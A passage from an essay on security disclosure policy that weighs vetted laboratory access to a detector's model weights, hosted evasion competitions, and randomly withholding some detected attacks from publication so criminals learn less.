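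Vetted access depends on keeping the material within a chosen group. Swire doubted this would work for computer security in general. In an earlier version of his argument, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, he concluded that security clearances and classified information are generally unsuitable for civilian systems. One reason, from his 2004 model, is that open disclosure offers more when there are many users to protect and no way to reach only the friendly ones. Ransbotham and Mitra add that the line between good and bad recipients is unclear, and that information is hard to keep secret once anyone has it.

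These objections are weaker for a model's weights than for a software flaw. Every user of a faulty program may need to know about the flaw to install the patch or take precautions, but a few independent laboratories could test a detector's weights and publish only the results. This would give customers a better check on the vendor's claims than they have now, but they would have to trust the laboratories, and one leak could give attackers the whole model.

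A company can also host its model and let outsiders submit files and see the verdicts, as the evasion competitions did from 2020. The company keeps the weights private, and the contestants still publish what they learn. This is a weaker test than releasing the weights, because a detector that withstands a few thousand queries may still fail against an attacker who has the weights.

Vendors also have to decide what to reveal about attacks they have detected. If a vendor promptly publishes every altered file it catches, criminals can assume that any file missing from the list got through. Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) suggests keeping a random 20% to 50% of detected attacks secret and publishing the rest after a random delay, once the defenders have cleaned up. If criminals send ten files and a vendor detects eight but keeps 30% of those secret, an average of 4.4 files will be missing from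 the published list, only two of which evaded detection. Criminals learn less from the list, but other defenders also learn about fewer attacks and learn about them later.
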